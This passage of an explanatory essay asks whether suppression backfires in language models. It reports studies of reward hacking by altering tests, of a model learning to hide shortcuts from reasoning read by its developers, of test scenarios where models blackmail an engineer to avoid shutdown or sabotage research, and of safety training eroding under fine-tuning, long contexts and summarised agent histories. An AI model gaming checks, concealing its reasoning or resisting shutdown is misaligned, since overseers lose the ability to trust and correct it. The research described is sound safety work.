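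Google has also described a case in which penalising one behaviour led a model to replace it with another unwanted one. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what a model is doing, including whether it is reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes.

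Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of the model's shortcuts that were missing from the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

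The 61% fall was in how often certain words appeared, not in how many shortcuts the model mentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number missing from the model's reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On these assumptions, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but it took about four times as many without mentioning them.

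Suppose a model can take a shortcut and either mention it in its reasoning or leave it out. Both versions earn the same reward for the task, but the penalty falls mainly on the one that mentions the shortcut. Each update then shifts probability from the open version to the silent one. This doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone, but the result is just as much of a problem for people who rely on the reasoning.

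In a comparison run where the visible reasoning could not be penalised, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training itself, probably caused the fall in mentions.

None of this is a rebound, because the penalty was in force the whole time. Writing about shortcuts, which the penalty acted on most directly, became less common, as it should under an effective penalty. The human equivalent would be a student in the white-bear experiment who learns to stop ringing the bell. The experimenter would record fewer thoughts of the bear, though the student might still think of it just as often.

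The 26% rise in signs of shortcuts looks more like an ironic increase, since the penalty was originally meant to discourage shortcuts. But reinforcement learning often increases shortcuts by itself, because they earn rewards. Attributing the rise to the penalty would require evidence that shortcuts rose less in the comparison run, and Cheng quotes results from that run only on how often the model mentioned shortcuts.

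The case gives some support to Anthropic's worry that training a model to suppress something can teach the model to hide it. It also suggests that a model's written reasoning is more likely to remain a usable record of what the model is doing if developers don't penalize that reasoning.

### Teaching the reasons

Another weakness of both penalties and examples is that a model may learn to behave well only in situations like those in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Anthropic's models. Its main tests put a model in charge of a task at a fictional organisation and gave it an unethical way to reach its goal. In one test it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and in others it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases.

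As an obvious first remedy, the researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model to imitate answers in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. They then varied what the answers contained.

| What the model imitated | Amount of text | Misaligned actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
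| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people who face dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training the model to imitate good behaviour made little difference, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Including the reasons for the behaviour made much more difference. Training on conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the model gave advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas resembling the test, with less than a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's statement of its values, the rate was 19%.

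The more important difference appeared in a broader automated audit of situations unlike the test. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misaligned behaviour there, while the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas resembling the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model could therefore do well on the test and still misbehave elsewhere.

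Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining wherever its safety training has gaps. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though some of its training applied only to the character called Claude. The researchers therefore also tried to change what a model falls back on, by training one on documents about Anthropic's statement of values and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. None of this material was aimed at the tests, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

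If a model falls back on pretraining in a situation its safety training didn't cover, its avoidance weakens. Its bad behaviour should then approach the level it would have had without safety training, with no reason to rise above that level as it would in an ironic increase. The audit result fits this prediction, since training on similar dilemmas didn't help in other situations.

These experiments don't quite repeat the comparison between penalty and replacement, because every version taught the model a good answer to imitate. They suggest that having a replacement isn't enough if the model learns it only for one kind of situation. A single company ran the experiments on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

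One of their variations is a small test of the Waluigi effect. Before some of the dilemmas, the researchers inserted an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve one's goals, which makes a model behave worse, but still trained the model to give highly ethical answers. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this reduced misaligned behaviour more than training without the instruction. If calling up a ruthless character and training against it made that character easier to bring back, the instruction should have made the training less effective.

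## Does a trained-away behaviour return more strongly after further training?

In people, rebound appears, if at all, after the experimenter lifts the ban. For a model trained to avoid a behaviour, the nearest equivalent is further training that no longer rewards the avoidance, or that rewards the behaviour itself. Companies often train an existing model further, for instance to adapt a general chatbot to legal work, and this can weaken its earlier safety training. Some researchers call this "rebound", but they usually mean that the old behaviour returns quickly, not that it becomes stronger than before.

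### Back to the old level, or past it?

A behaviour rebounds in the human sense only if it rises above the level it had before the avoidance training. Even such a rise may not be a rebound, because some kinds of further training would make any model behave worse. Suppose the company that made the polite chatbot later trains both of its copies on the same insult-filled film scripts. The table gives invented numbers of insults per 1,000 replies.

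| | Originally | After avoidance training | After the film scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A, trained to avoid insults | 200 | 2 | 600 |
| Copy B, never trained to avoid them | 200 | – | 700 |

Copy A now insults people three times as often as it did originally, but the avoidance training still reduces insults, because copy B insults people even more often. The increase would be ironic only if copy A insulted people more often than copy B. If the further training had nothing to do with insults, copy B would probably stay near the original 200, which would then be a fair standard by itself.

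Speed is a separate matter. Copy A might return from 2 insults to 200 after very little training and then stay there.

### Language models as springs

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed an influential explanation for the quick return, which is that language models are elastic. They divide elasticity into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of outputs. Rebound means that the more deeply developers have aligned a model, the faster it returns to that distribution when further training pushes the other way. They define a model as elastic if a simple procedure can bring it back to within a small distance of the original, using far less data than the alignment did. A model can meet this definition without overshooting the original.

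Their argument starts from data compression. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving likely tokens short codes. The code for a token with probability *p* needs about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, which is the token's surprisal. Ji and colleagues therefore treat the pretraining text, the alignment examples and the later training data as one collection that a model of limited size has to compress. They derive that when a small amount of later data disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

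change in distance from a dataset ∝ 1 / (size of the dataset).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the same disturbance changes the model's distance from the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much as its distance from the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

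The derivation assumes that the model fits all the data together, whereas developers train on one dataset after another. The comparison with springs is also limited, because a real spring swings past its resting length when released, while the theory describes springs that have already settled. The theory predicts a return to the pretrained state and gives no reason to expect the model to go further.

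Ji and colleagues tested resistance by saving three snapshots of each model during alignment training, then training later snapshots to imitate earlier ones and earlier snapshots to imitate later ones. Training later snapshots to imitate earlier ones produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes the difference was tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The error also depends on how predictable the imitated text is, so the comparison may not measure resistance alone.

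To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. A classifier judged how often the models' own reviews were positive. A second version used safe and unsafe answers instead of reviews. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of models with less. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretrained state.

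The worse final scores are the closest this experiment comes to an ironic effect, since models given more positive training ended up more negative after the negative reviews. If the trend continued down to models with no positive training, it would be an ironic increase. But the smallest amount was 1,000 positive reviews, and Ji and colleagues list no model that went straight to the negative ones. They describe the end point as a return to the pretrained distribution and do not claim that any model went beyond it. Even a score below the original model's would be ambiguous, because training on negative reviews would make any model more negative.

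Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial decline was faster in the larger ones. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama that had been pretrained on more text, as the theory predicts. When Ji and colleagues reversed the order, training models on negative reviews first and positive ones second, the models were still elastic. Elasticity is therefore not specific to models trained to avoid something undesirable.

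### Does more avoidance training make things worse?

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts this account and attributes the faster decline of deeply aligned models to a stronger restoring force. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) took pretrained models, trained them to answer dangerous requests safely for varying numbers of steps, and then trained them on unsafe answers. The models' safety quickly fell to its original level, however long the first stage had lasted. Models that had learned to give harmful advice also reverted quickly when trained on good advice.

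Huang and colleagues derive a "rebound force" from the mathematics of training. In a simplified case with one-token answers, it is

−*a* × *N*<sub>safe</sub> + (1 − *a*) × *N*<sub>unsafe</sub>,

where *a* is the probability of a safe answer. *N* measures how narrow the range of answers is. It is 1 if the model has only one safe answer and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ones. Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *N*<sub>unsafe</sub> is 0.1. With a single safe answer, the force is −0.89, a strong pull away from safety. With ten, it is only −0.08.

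The experiments fit this prediction. Models that had learned one fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models that had learned varied ones, though both started equally safe. This happened even when the second round of training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

A training update depends on the difference between the training text and the model's current predictions. Huang and colleagues call the predictions' contribution to the update the "rebound force". When the model already predicts the training text perfectly, this force and the text's contribution cancel. The rebound force is therefore not a stored urge to misbehave, and it doesn't require anything like Wegner's monitoring process.

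The researchers also looked for traces of the first stage in models whose safety had returned to its original level. These models still gave the safe answers a higher probability than the original model did. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.04 after the longest safety training, compared with −1.38 originally, so tokens were about 40% more probable on geometric average. Models with longer safety training also relearned safe behaviour faster. These traces favoured avoiding the forbidden behaviour, whereas an ironic process should have left traces favouring it.

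### A comparison with models that had no safety training

OpenAI has come closer to comparing copy A with copy B. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studies how training a model on bad advice about one subject makes it behave badly in general. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

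The researchers gave the same training to a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Both this version and the safety-trained one became highly misaligned, with no meaningful difference between them. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, for giving bad advice. The helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version.

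If safety training caused a rebound, the models that had received it should have behaved worse than the helpful-only models after further training. They behaved about as well in one experiment and better in the other. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained the helpful-only GPT-4o to answer every request, and the helpful-only o3-mini still refused some. The tests also covered many kinds of bad behaviour rather than one that the developers had specifically trained away.

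*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by comparing the probabilities that three versions of a model gave to harmful answers. The probabilities were low in the aligned version, but similarly high in the pretrained version and in one later trained to write insecure code. Further training seems to have undone the alignment without making harmful answers much more likely than they were before it.

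### Bringing back unlearned knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private information or dangerous biology. Knowledge of a fact is easier to measure than rudeness because the model's answer is either right or wrong. Researchers have tested many ways to restore unlearned knowledge.

In an early test, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had a model unlearn facts that it could not work out from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining did not include the tested facts, so any recovery beyond guessing had to come from information still in the weights. They calculated

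recovery = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

Deeb and Roger found that recovery was at least 88% for facts learned in pretraining, with every unlearning method they tested. The original model gets the same retraining as a control, so an ironic increase would push recovery above 100%, but they describe accuracy as returning close to its original level. They also taught a model invented birthdays after pretraining, then tried to remove them with unlearning methods. Recovery was below 35% with two of the three methods, so developers may find it easier to remove information that a model has learned recently.

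A newer study, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), does report accuracy above the original level. The researchers had a model with 6 billion weights unlearn text from scientific abstracts and computer code in a series of 100 requests, then briefly retrained it on the same text. The model's accuracy on this text before unlearning was 78.9%. The table shows the results for their mildest setting.

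| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the error on the text | 16.8% | 80.8% |
| Increase the error, but keep training on other text | 78.8% | 81.8% |
| Increase the error, but penalise changes on other text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Treat the text as a rejected answer | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| Treat it as a rejected answer, but penalise changes on other text | 78.8% | 83.8% |
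| Train on random labels | 0.4% | 80.5% |

Every method ended above 78.9%, but the pattern doesn't fit a rebound caused by suppression, which should be strongest where accuracy had fallen most. The three methods that had barely reduced accuracy ended higher than the three that had nearly eliminated it, and the highest score, 83.8%, came from a model that had lost only 0.1 percentage points.

A simpler explanation is that Xu and colleagues retrained the models on the same text they used to test them, and more training on that text would help almost any model. They suggest instead that unlearning might strengthen features related to the text, which relearning then uses. Giving the original model the same extra training would help decide between these explanations, but their results table does not include that control.

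The increase also does not always occur. After a single unlearning request, models trained with two of the methods recovered to only about 77%. Relearning could not repair the damage from the most aggressive setting, but that setting also severely damaged the model's performance on text it was supposed to retain. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), relearned models still performed below the original, and the gap was wider when they had unlearned more.

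### Models that never learned it

Quick recovery of trained-away knowledge suggests that the model still had it, but judging whether recovery is quick requires a comparison. Deeb and Roger raise this objection to tests that only count the training steps needed to relearn something. The natural comparison is a model that never learned the information, which developers can create by filtering it out of the pretraining data.

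O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed documents related to dangerous biology. The models did well on other subjects but had little knowledge of this one. They substantially resisted further training meant to teach it, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with existing methods after pretraining. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

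*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering with unlearning. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained on filtered data needed 1.5 to 13 times as many tokens to regain the filtered subject as the unlearned model did, depending on the filtering method. This gap grew with model size.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, made the comparison more carefully in chess. They trained some models on games but never on predicting the reply to a check. Other models learned this skill and then lost it, either through unlearning or because the researchers stopped training it. When the models were then trained on these replies, those that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as those that had lost it, even when both started from the same level. The difference was much less clear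 in ordinary web text, where models that had never learned a grammatical rule needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as models that had learned and lost it.

Even the chess models without the skill learned it quickly. At their most advanced stage, they needed at most 7.5% as many tokens as an untrained model, because they had already learned much of what the skill requires from training on the rest of the game. Fast learning therefore doesn't prove that a model once had an ability.

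This also limits what filtering can achieve. Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens were only 0.055% of the pretraining data in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. In their own experiment, Marosi and Antal removed nearly all text about the programming language Rust from the training data of a model with 7 billion weights. When they later restored the text, the model closed half of its accuracy gap with 2.1% of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

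One of the chess results resembles the end of suppression more closely. After unlearning, Marosi and Antal resumed ordinary training but still left out replies to check. Within 12 steps, some models again gave legal escapes 81% to 91% of the combined probability of legal escapes and moves that left the king in danger. Models that had never had the skill hardly changed. The skill returned without anyone retraining it, much as Clark and colleagues' participants thought of the taped story again without being asked to. But Marosi and Antal do not report that the skill rose above its level before unlearning.

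### Savings without an ironic process

People relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this by memorising lists of nonsense syllables, relearning them later, and calculating the "savings" in effort. If a list takes 20 repetitions at first and 8 the second time, the savings are (20 − 8) / 20, or 60%. Savings show that something remains in memory even when a person can't recall the list, but they don't show that the person will eventually know the list better than someone who never forgot it.

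A lost language can leave similar traces in a model. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that were trained on one language and then switched to another, like children adopted from abroad. When models first trained on German were trained on it again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models with no earlier training in German (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%). The advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced the models' earliest layers, which suggests that these layers had kept traces of the sounds of German.

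The switch to another language did not require the models to avoid German, so the savings cannot have come from monitoring for a forbidden language. Fast relearning after unlearning or safety training can have the same ordinary cause. Fast relearning supports the claim that training suppressed a behaviour without removing it, but it does not show that anything kept the behaviour active, because a model can relearn quickly either way.

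Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* how such traces can survive and later fade. They pretrained small models on an artificial language, then continued training them on text that used only half of its grammatical rules, without penalising the other half. The models soon almost stopped using the omitted rules but could still interpret text that used them. This ability declined only after far more training, as small random changes accumulated in the weights.

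Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, roughly doubles the time before a model stops using the missing rules but quadruples the time before it begins to lose its understanding of them. If chatbots follow the same pattern, a short round of avoidance training would leave most of the old ability in place, while a much longer one might gradually erode it. By contrast, a monitor that kept the forbidden behaviour active should preserve the ability for as long as the avoidance continued.

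## Could load make a trained model do more of what it was trained to avoid?

In ironic process theory, suppression backfires while people are attempting it, if they are busy, hurried or distracted. The polite chatbot would show an equivalent effect if, with its weights unchanged, a long document, a list of rules or a second task made it insult people more often than it would have if its developer had never trained it to be polite.

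No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction directly. Many experiments have put language models under some form of load, but a rise in bad behaviour under load is hard to interpret. It could be weakened avoidance, an ironic increase, or part of a general decline in which the model gets worse at unrelated tasks too.

### Does a model have the parts the theory needs?

Wegner's explanation needs an effortful operating process, a monitoring process that makes the target more active, and a limited capacity that only the operating process uses.

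A chatbot whose politeness is built into its weights has no clear equivalent of the operating process, because a polite reply takes no extra steps that another task could interrupt. Load might still matter, because the chatbot has to recognise from the text that a user is being hostile. A hundred pages of other material might make that harder and so weaken the effect of the training, but the chatbot would then also have less provocation to respond to.

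Written reasoning is more like an operating process. A model might note that the user is upset, consider how a sharp reply would sound, and then write a calm one. A tight length limit could cut this reasoning short, and a competing task could replace it.

A monitor in Wegner's sense has to make insults more likely to come out, as well as recognise them. Ramnauth and Scassellati found no consistent evidence that banning a concept makes it more active than mentioning it does, but they suggest that it might when suppression is more demanding or lasts longer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* argues that checking for a forbidden answer pulls the whole text towards it. Giving the model a structure to follow instead reduced the pull, but a structure also gives the model something else to write, so it could help even if the model never checks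 anything. Anthropic's experiment with France is the best-tested case of a model using a concept to avoid it, and there the concept reduced mistakes.

Language models do have limited capacity in some respects. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far. The share that token *i* receives is

exp(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*a*<sub>*j*</sub>),

where *a* is a score for how relevant the head finds each token. Suppose a rule in the prompt takes up one token with a score of 5, and every other token scores 0. With 1,000 other tokens, the rule receives 13% of the head's attention. With 10,000, it receives 1.5%. The head could compensate by giving the rule a higher score, so a longer text does not have to cause a failure.

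*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews experiments that suggest similar limits. In one, small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned to detect whether each item in a sequence matched the item *n* places earlier. Their attention became more spread out as *n* increased. In another, models read a stream of updates to several variables and had to report the latest value of each. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two variables but was right less than 5% of the time with 46, even though the text was not any longer.

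The theory also requires load to weaken the operating process but not the monitor. In a language model, both processes would presumably rely on the same attention heads and activations, and there is no known reason why load would disrupt one but not the other.

The closest evidence comes from models that can use tools, such as a program for sending email. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these models still represent the harmfulness of a request but turn it into a refusal differently and less robustly. A model can therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. But much of the change appears as soon as the prompt makes a tool available, before the model has to use it, so load is an unlikely cause. There is also no sign that recognising harm makes the model more inclined to cause it.

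### Less room to reason

Written reasoning lets a model use the results of one step in the next. Cutting that reasoning short is the nearest equivalent to the time pressure in Wegner and Erber's word-association experiment. However, a hurried person can choose what to skip, whereas a model with a strict limit has to answer from wherever its reasoning stopped.

This could undermine avoidance only if avoidance depends on the reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether it does in four openly available reasoning models, using 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. They trained a probe on each model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. Given a random pair of harmful requests, one that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, the probe scored the refused request higher 84% to 95% of the time, depending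 on the model.

The researchers then cut the reasoning off after a fifth of its length and had the model answer eight times from that point. The eight answers usually agreed on whether to refuse, and longer reasoning rarely changed the outcome. Removing all the reasoning left the usual outcome the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Three of the models complied more often when they reasoned, so removing their reasoning would make them refuse harmful requests more often. Removing it made the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, refuse less often.

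*SafeRBench* (2025) also found mixed effects when it switched reasoning on and off within the Qwen-3 family. Reasoning made the smallest and largest models riskier but mid-sized ones safer. Neither study ran the same comparison on versions without safety training, so neither could identify an ironic increase.

Judging whether a request is harmful may not take much reasoning. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), models learned to classify text as harmful or harmless about as well from one-sentence explanations, averaging 15 tokens, as from full-length ones. Reasoning seems to matter more when a harmful purpose is not stated openly. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that models refused such requests more often when they had more room to reason. A strict limit on reasoning might therefore weaken avoidance that depends on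 working something out, but not the habit of answering an obvious insult calmly.

### A second task

The second task in psychology experiments is often to remember a number, which people must keep rehearsing to avoid forgetting. A language model can look back at the number in its prompt, so the same task may put almost no load on it.

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) provides some evidence of this. The researchers gave five models, with 4 to 14 billion weights, the same problems under different kinds of load. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers when the models also had another task.

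| Other task | Maths problems | Chains of facts | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 97.2 | 45.0 |
| Remember three words | 88.5 | 95.9 | 38.5 |
| Count keywords | 82.2 | 94.8 | 40.8 |
| Do arithmetic | 85.1 | 94.3 | 38.6 |

Remembering words affected the analogies but not the maths problems. Counting and arithmetic lowered accuracy on all three kinds of problem. Mixing up the sentences of several maths problems had an even larger effect, lowering accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1% without adding any text, so load depends on more than length. The models weren't trying to avoid anything, so these results show a general decline in performance.

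A second task can also change how a model does the first. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) compared how models interpreted sentences when they also had to solve arithmetic problems and when they saw the same problems but could ignore them. Several models relied more on plausibility and less on grammar when they had to solve the problems. Given "the dog was bitten by the man", for example, a model that relies on plausibility would conclude that the dog did the biting. Falling back on a familiar pattern like this could weaken a model's avoidance of insults if the familiar pattern were an insult, but it wouldn't make insults more common than before training.

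*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) came closer to testing avoidance. Three models had to follow a rule about the form of their answer while also doing other tasks. They followed 86% to 89% of the rules without the extra tasks, and 67% to 72% with five arithmetic problems added.

When a single arithmetic problem was added, compliance with a rule to end the answer with a particular phrase fell by 50 percentage points in one model and 17 in the others. Compliance with bans on particular words did not fall in any model, and compliance with a ban on commas fell in only one, by 11 points. Mittal suggests that a ban is easier to keep because it applies to every token, whereas a rule about the ending can lose its effect before the model gets there.

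In Mittal's results, avoidance stayed stable during a general decline, whereas ironic process theory would lead us to expect bans to fail first. The evidence is limited, because each kind of rule appeared in only six prompts, which Mittal repeated with three sets of additional problems. The forbidden words may also not have been very tempting. These results concern avoidance that a model is instructed to practise rather than avoidance it learned in training.

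### Many instructions at once

A model given a long list of instructions has to pick out the relevant ones as it writes and satisfy them all in one answer. People given such a list would mostly struggle to remember it. For a model, the list stays in its context, but the items compete for attention.

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) had 20 models write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. Asked to include 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them. Some models were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, others declined steadily, and the weakest dropped quickly before levelling off. Most errors were omissions.

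These limits are already out of date. In May 2026 the software company Arize repeated the test for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It roughly reproduced the old results with the old models, but newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half by 2,000. A load that overwhelms one model may barely affect another, so experiments have to adjust the load to the model.

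How well a model seems to cope with many rules also depends on how success is measured. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five recent models between 10 and 160 rules of several kinds, such as word limits, required words and forbidden words. With 80 or more rules, no model produced an answer that obeyed all of them. Even a model that follows each of 80 rules with a probability of 95% would obey all of them less than 2% of the time (0.95<sup>80</sup> is about 0.017). Kutomanov instead counted individual successes, with rules that told GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to replace one word with another. It could handle about 37 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right.

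All of this is evidence of a general decline in following instructions. It is only weak evidence about behaviour that a model avoids without being instructed to, and leaving out a required word is a different failure from using a forbidden one. A relevant experiment would give the polite chatbot hundreds of formatting rules, none of them about manners, and count its insults.

### Long contexts

A long text spreads attention over more tokens and moves the request further from the answer. The nearest equivalent for a person might be background noise. Length alone doesn't reliably produce the rebound that Wegner's theory predicts under load. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, filler text after a ban usually made the forbidden word less probable.

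Several studies have tested whether models still avoid what they were trained to avoid when the text they are given is long. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks that required tools, followed by up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without the extra text and about 40% with it. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the main text.

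A model that refuses less does not necessarily do more harm. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could not complete even harmless tasks, so its results combine weakened avoidance with severe general decline. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also halved, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of its new refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 shows the clearest sign of weakened avoidance. With up to 50,000 extra tokens, it refused slightly less and completed more of the harmful tasks, while its performance on harmless ones held up fairly well. None of these models had a counterpart without safety training, so the results can't show whether any of them became more harmful than it would have been without that training.

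Load weakened other trained avoidance less. Fu and colleagues placed openly harmful requests in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. On average, 15 models responded safely 95% of the time, compared with 100% without the surrounding text. The decline was slight in most models, with fourteen still responding safely at least 91% of the time, but serious in Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 55%. Some attempts to get around safety training deliberately overload a model, but they usually disguise the request as well, so their success can't be attributed to load alone.

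Eliav tested whether models make things up or agree with false statements, two behaviours that developers try to discourage in nearly all chatbots. The models answered questions about an invented universe after reading between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens about it. Their recall was nearly perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. Yet in 5,760 questions about facts that the text did not contain, no model invented an answer, and agreement with false statements never exceeded 8.3%. As the text approached the maximum length a model could handle, the model declined to answer more often, up to 79–90% of the time. An ironic process should have produced more invention and more agreement, but the models got worse in general while they continued to avoid both behaviours.

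Rules in the prompt seem more vulnerable. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models investigate a software fault under eight style rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. Some sessions included descriptions of 20 irrelevant tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of its answers after five turns but 33% after 16, while always including the incident number. Two of the three other models with comparable data showed the same pattern, and the third, Gemma 4, almost never broke a rule.

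This can be reconciled with Mittal's apparently opposite finding that bans are robust. A model that loses track of a ban goes back to what it would normally do. It would probably use bullet points in a long technical report, but it would seldom use an arbitrary forbidden word. Gamage did not measure how often the models used bullet points without the rule. If they would have done so in nearly every report, using them in 67% despite the rule is weakened avoidance.

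### Long conversations

A model's weights stay the same throughout a long conversation, so it doesn't get tired as a person does. But with each turn, the text it is continuing contains more of what the user and the model have written.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a conversation's length from that of its subject. They measured how closely three models' activations matched their usual helpful character in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to that character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how closely the next reply matched that character. If length acted as a load, the long coding conversations should also have moved the models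 away from it.

Persistent pressure from a user makes more difference. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all of a Llama model's replies were safe at the start of one set of conversations, but only about 45% were by the eleventh turn. The model's earlier concessions remain in the text and may encourage further ones, although the study does not establish that this text is the only cause. The model's avoidance weakened, but a model that had never learned to refuse might have given even fewer safe replies.

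Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a test that used rules from the conversation itself. Over 50 turns, compliance fell by more than 11% with one rule and by more than 38% with several. Replacing a rule partway through brought compliance back to its initial level, though it then fell faster. This recovery suggests that the models were losing track of old rules, not that long conversations made them unable to follow rules.

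### Long agent runs

An agent is a model that works through a task by using tools, often for hours. When its history becomes too long, the surrounding software may replace older parts with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how this affects whether models follow rules. Chen gave seven models nine tasks each, in which the obvious way to fulfil a request would break a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Unusually, Chen also ran the tasks without any rule, which makes it possible to distinguish weakened avoidance from an ironic increase.

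| Condition | All seven models | DeepSeek-V4 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 47% | 37% | 48% |
| Rule visible | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| History summarised | 30% | 59% | 59% |

On average, summarising weakened avoidance, but the models still took the forbidden action less often than they did without a rule (30% of runs against 47%). DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 took it more often than at their own baselines, which is the pattern expected from an ironic increase. But each model's figure comes from only 27 runs. DeepSeek-V4 took the action in 16 runs, against 10 at baseline, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −4 to 48 percentage points. With seven models, one or two such differences could also easily occur by chance.

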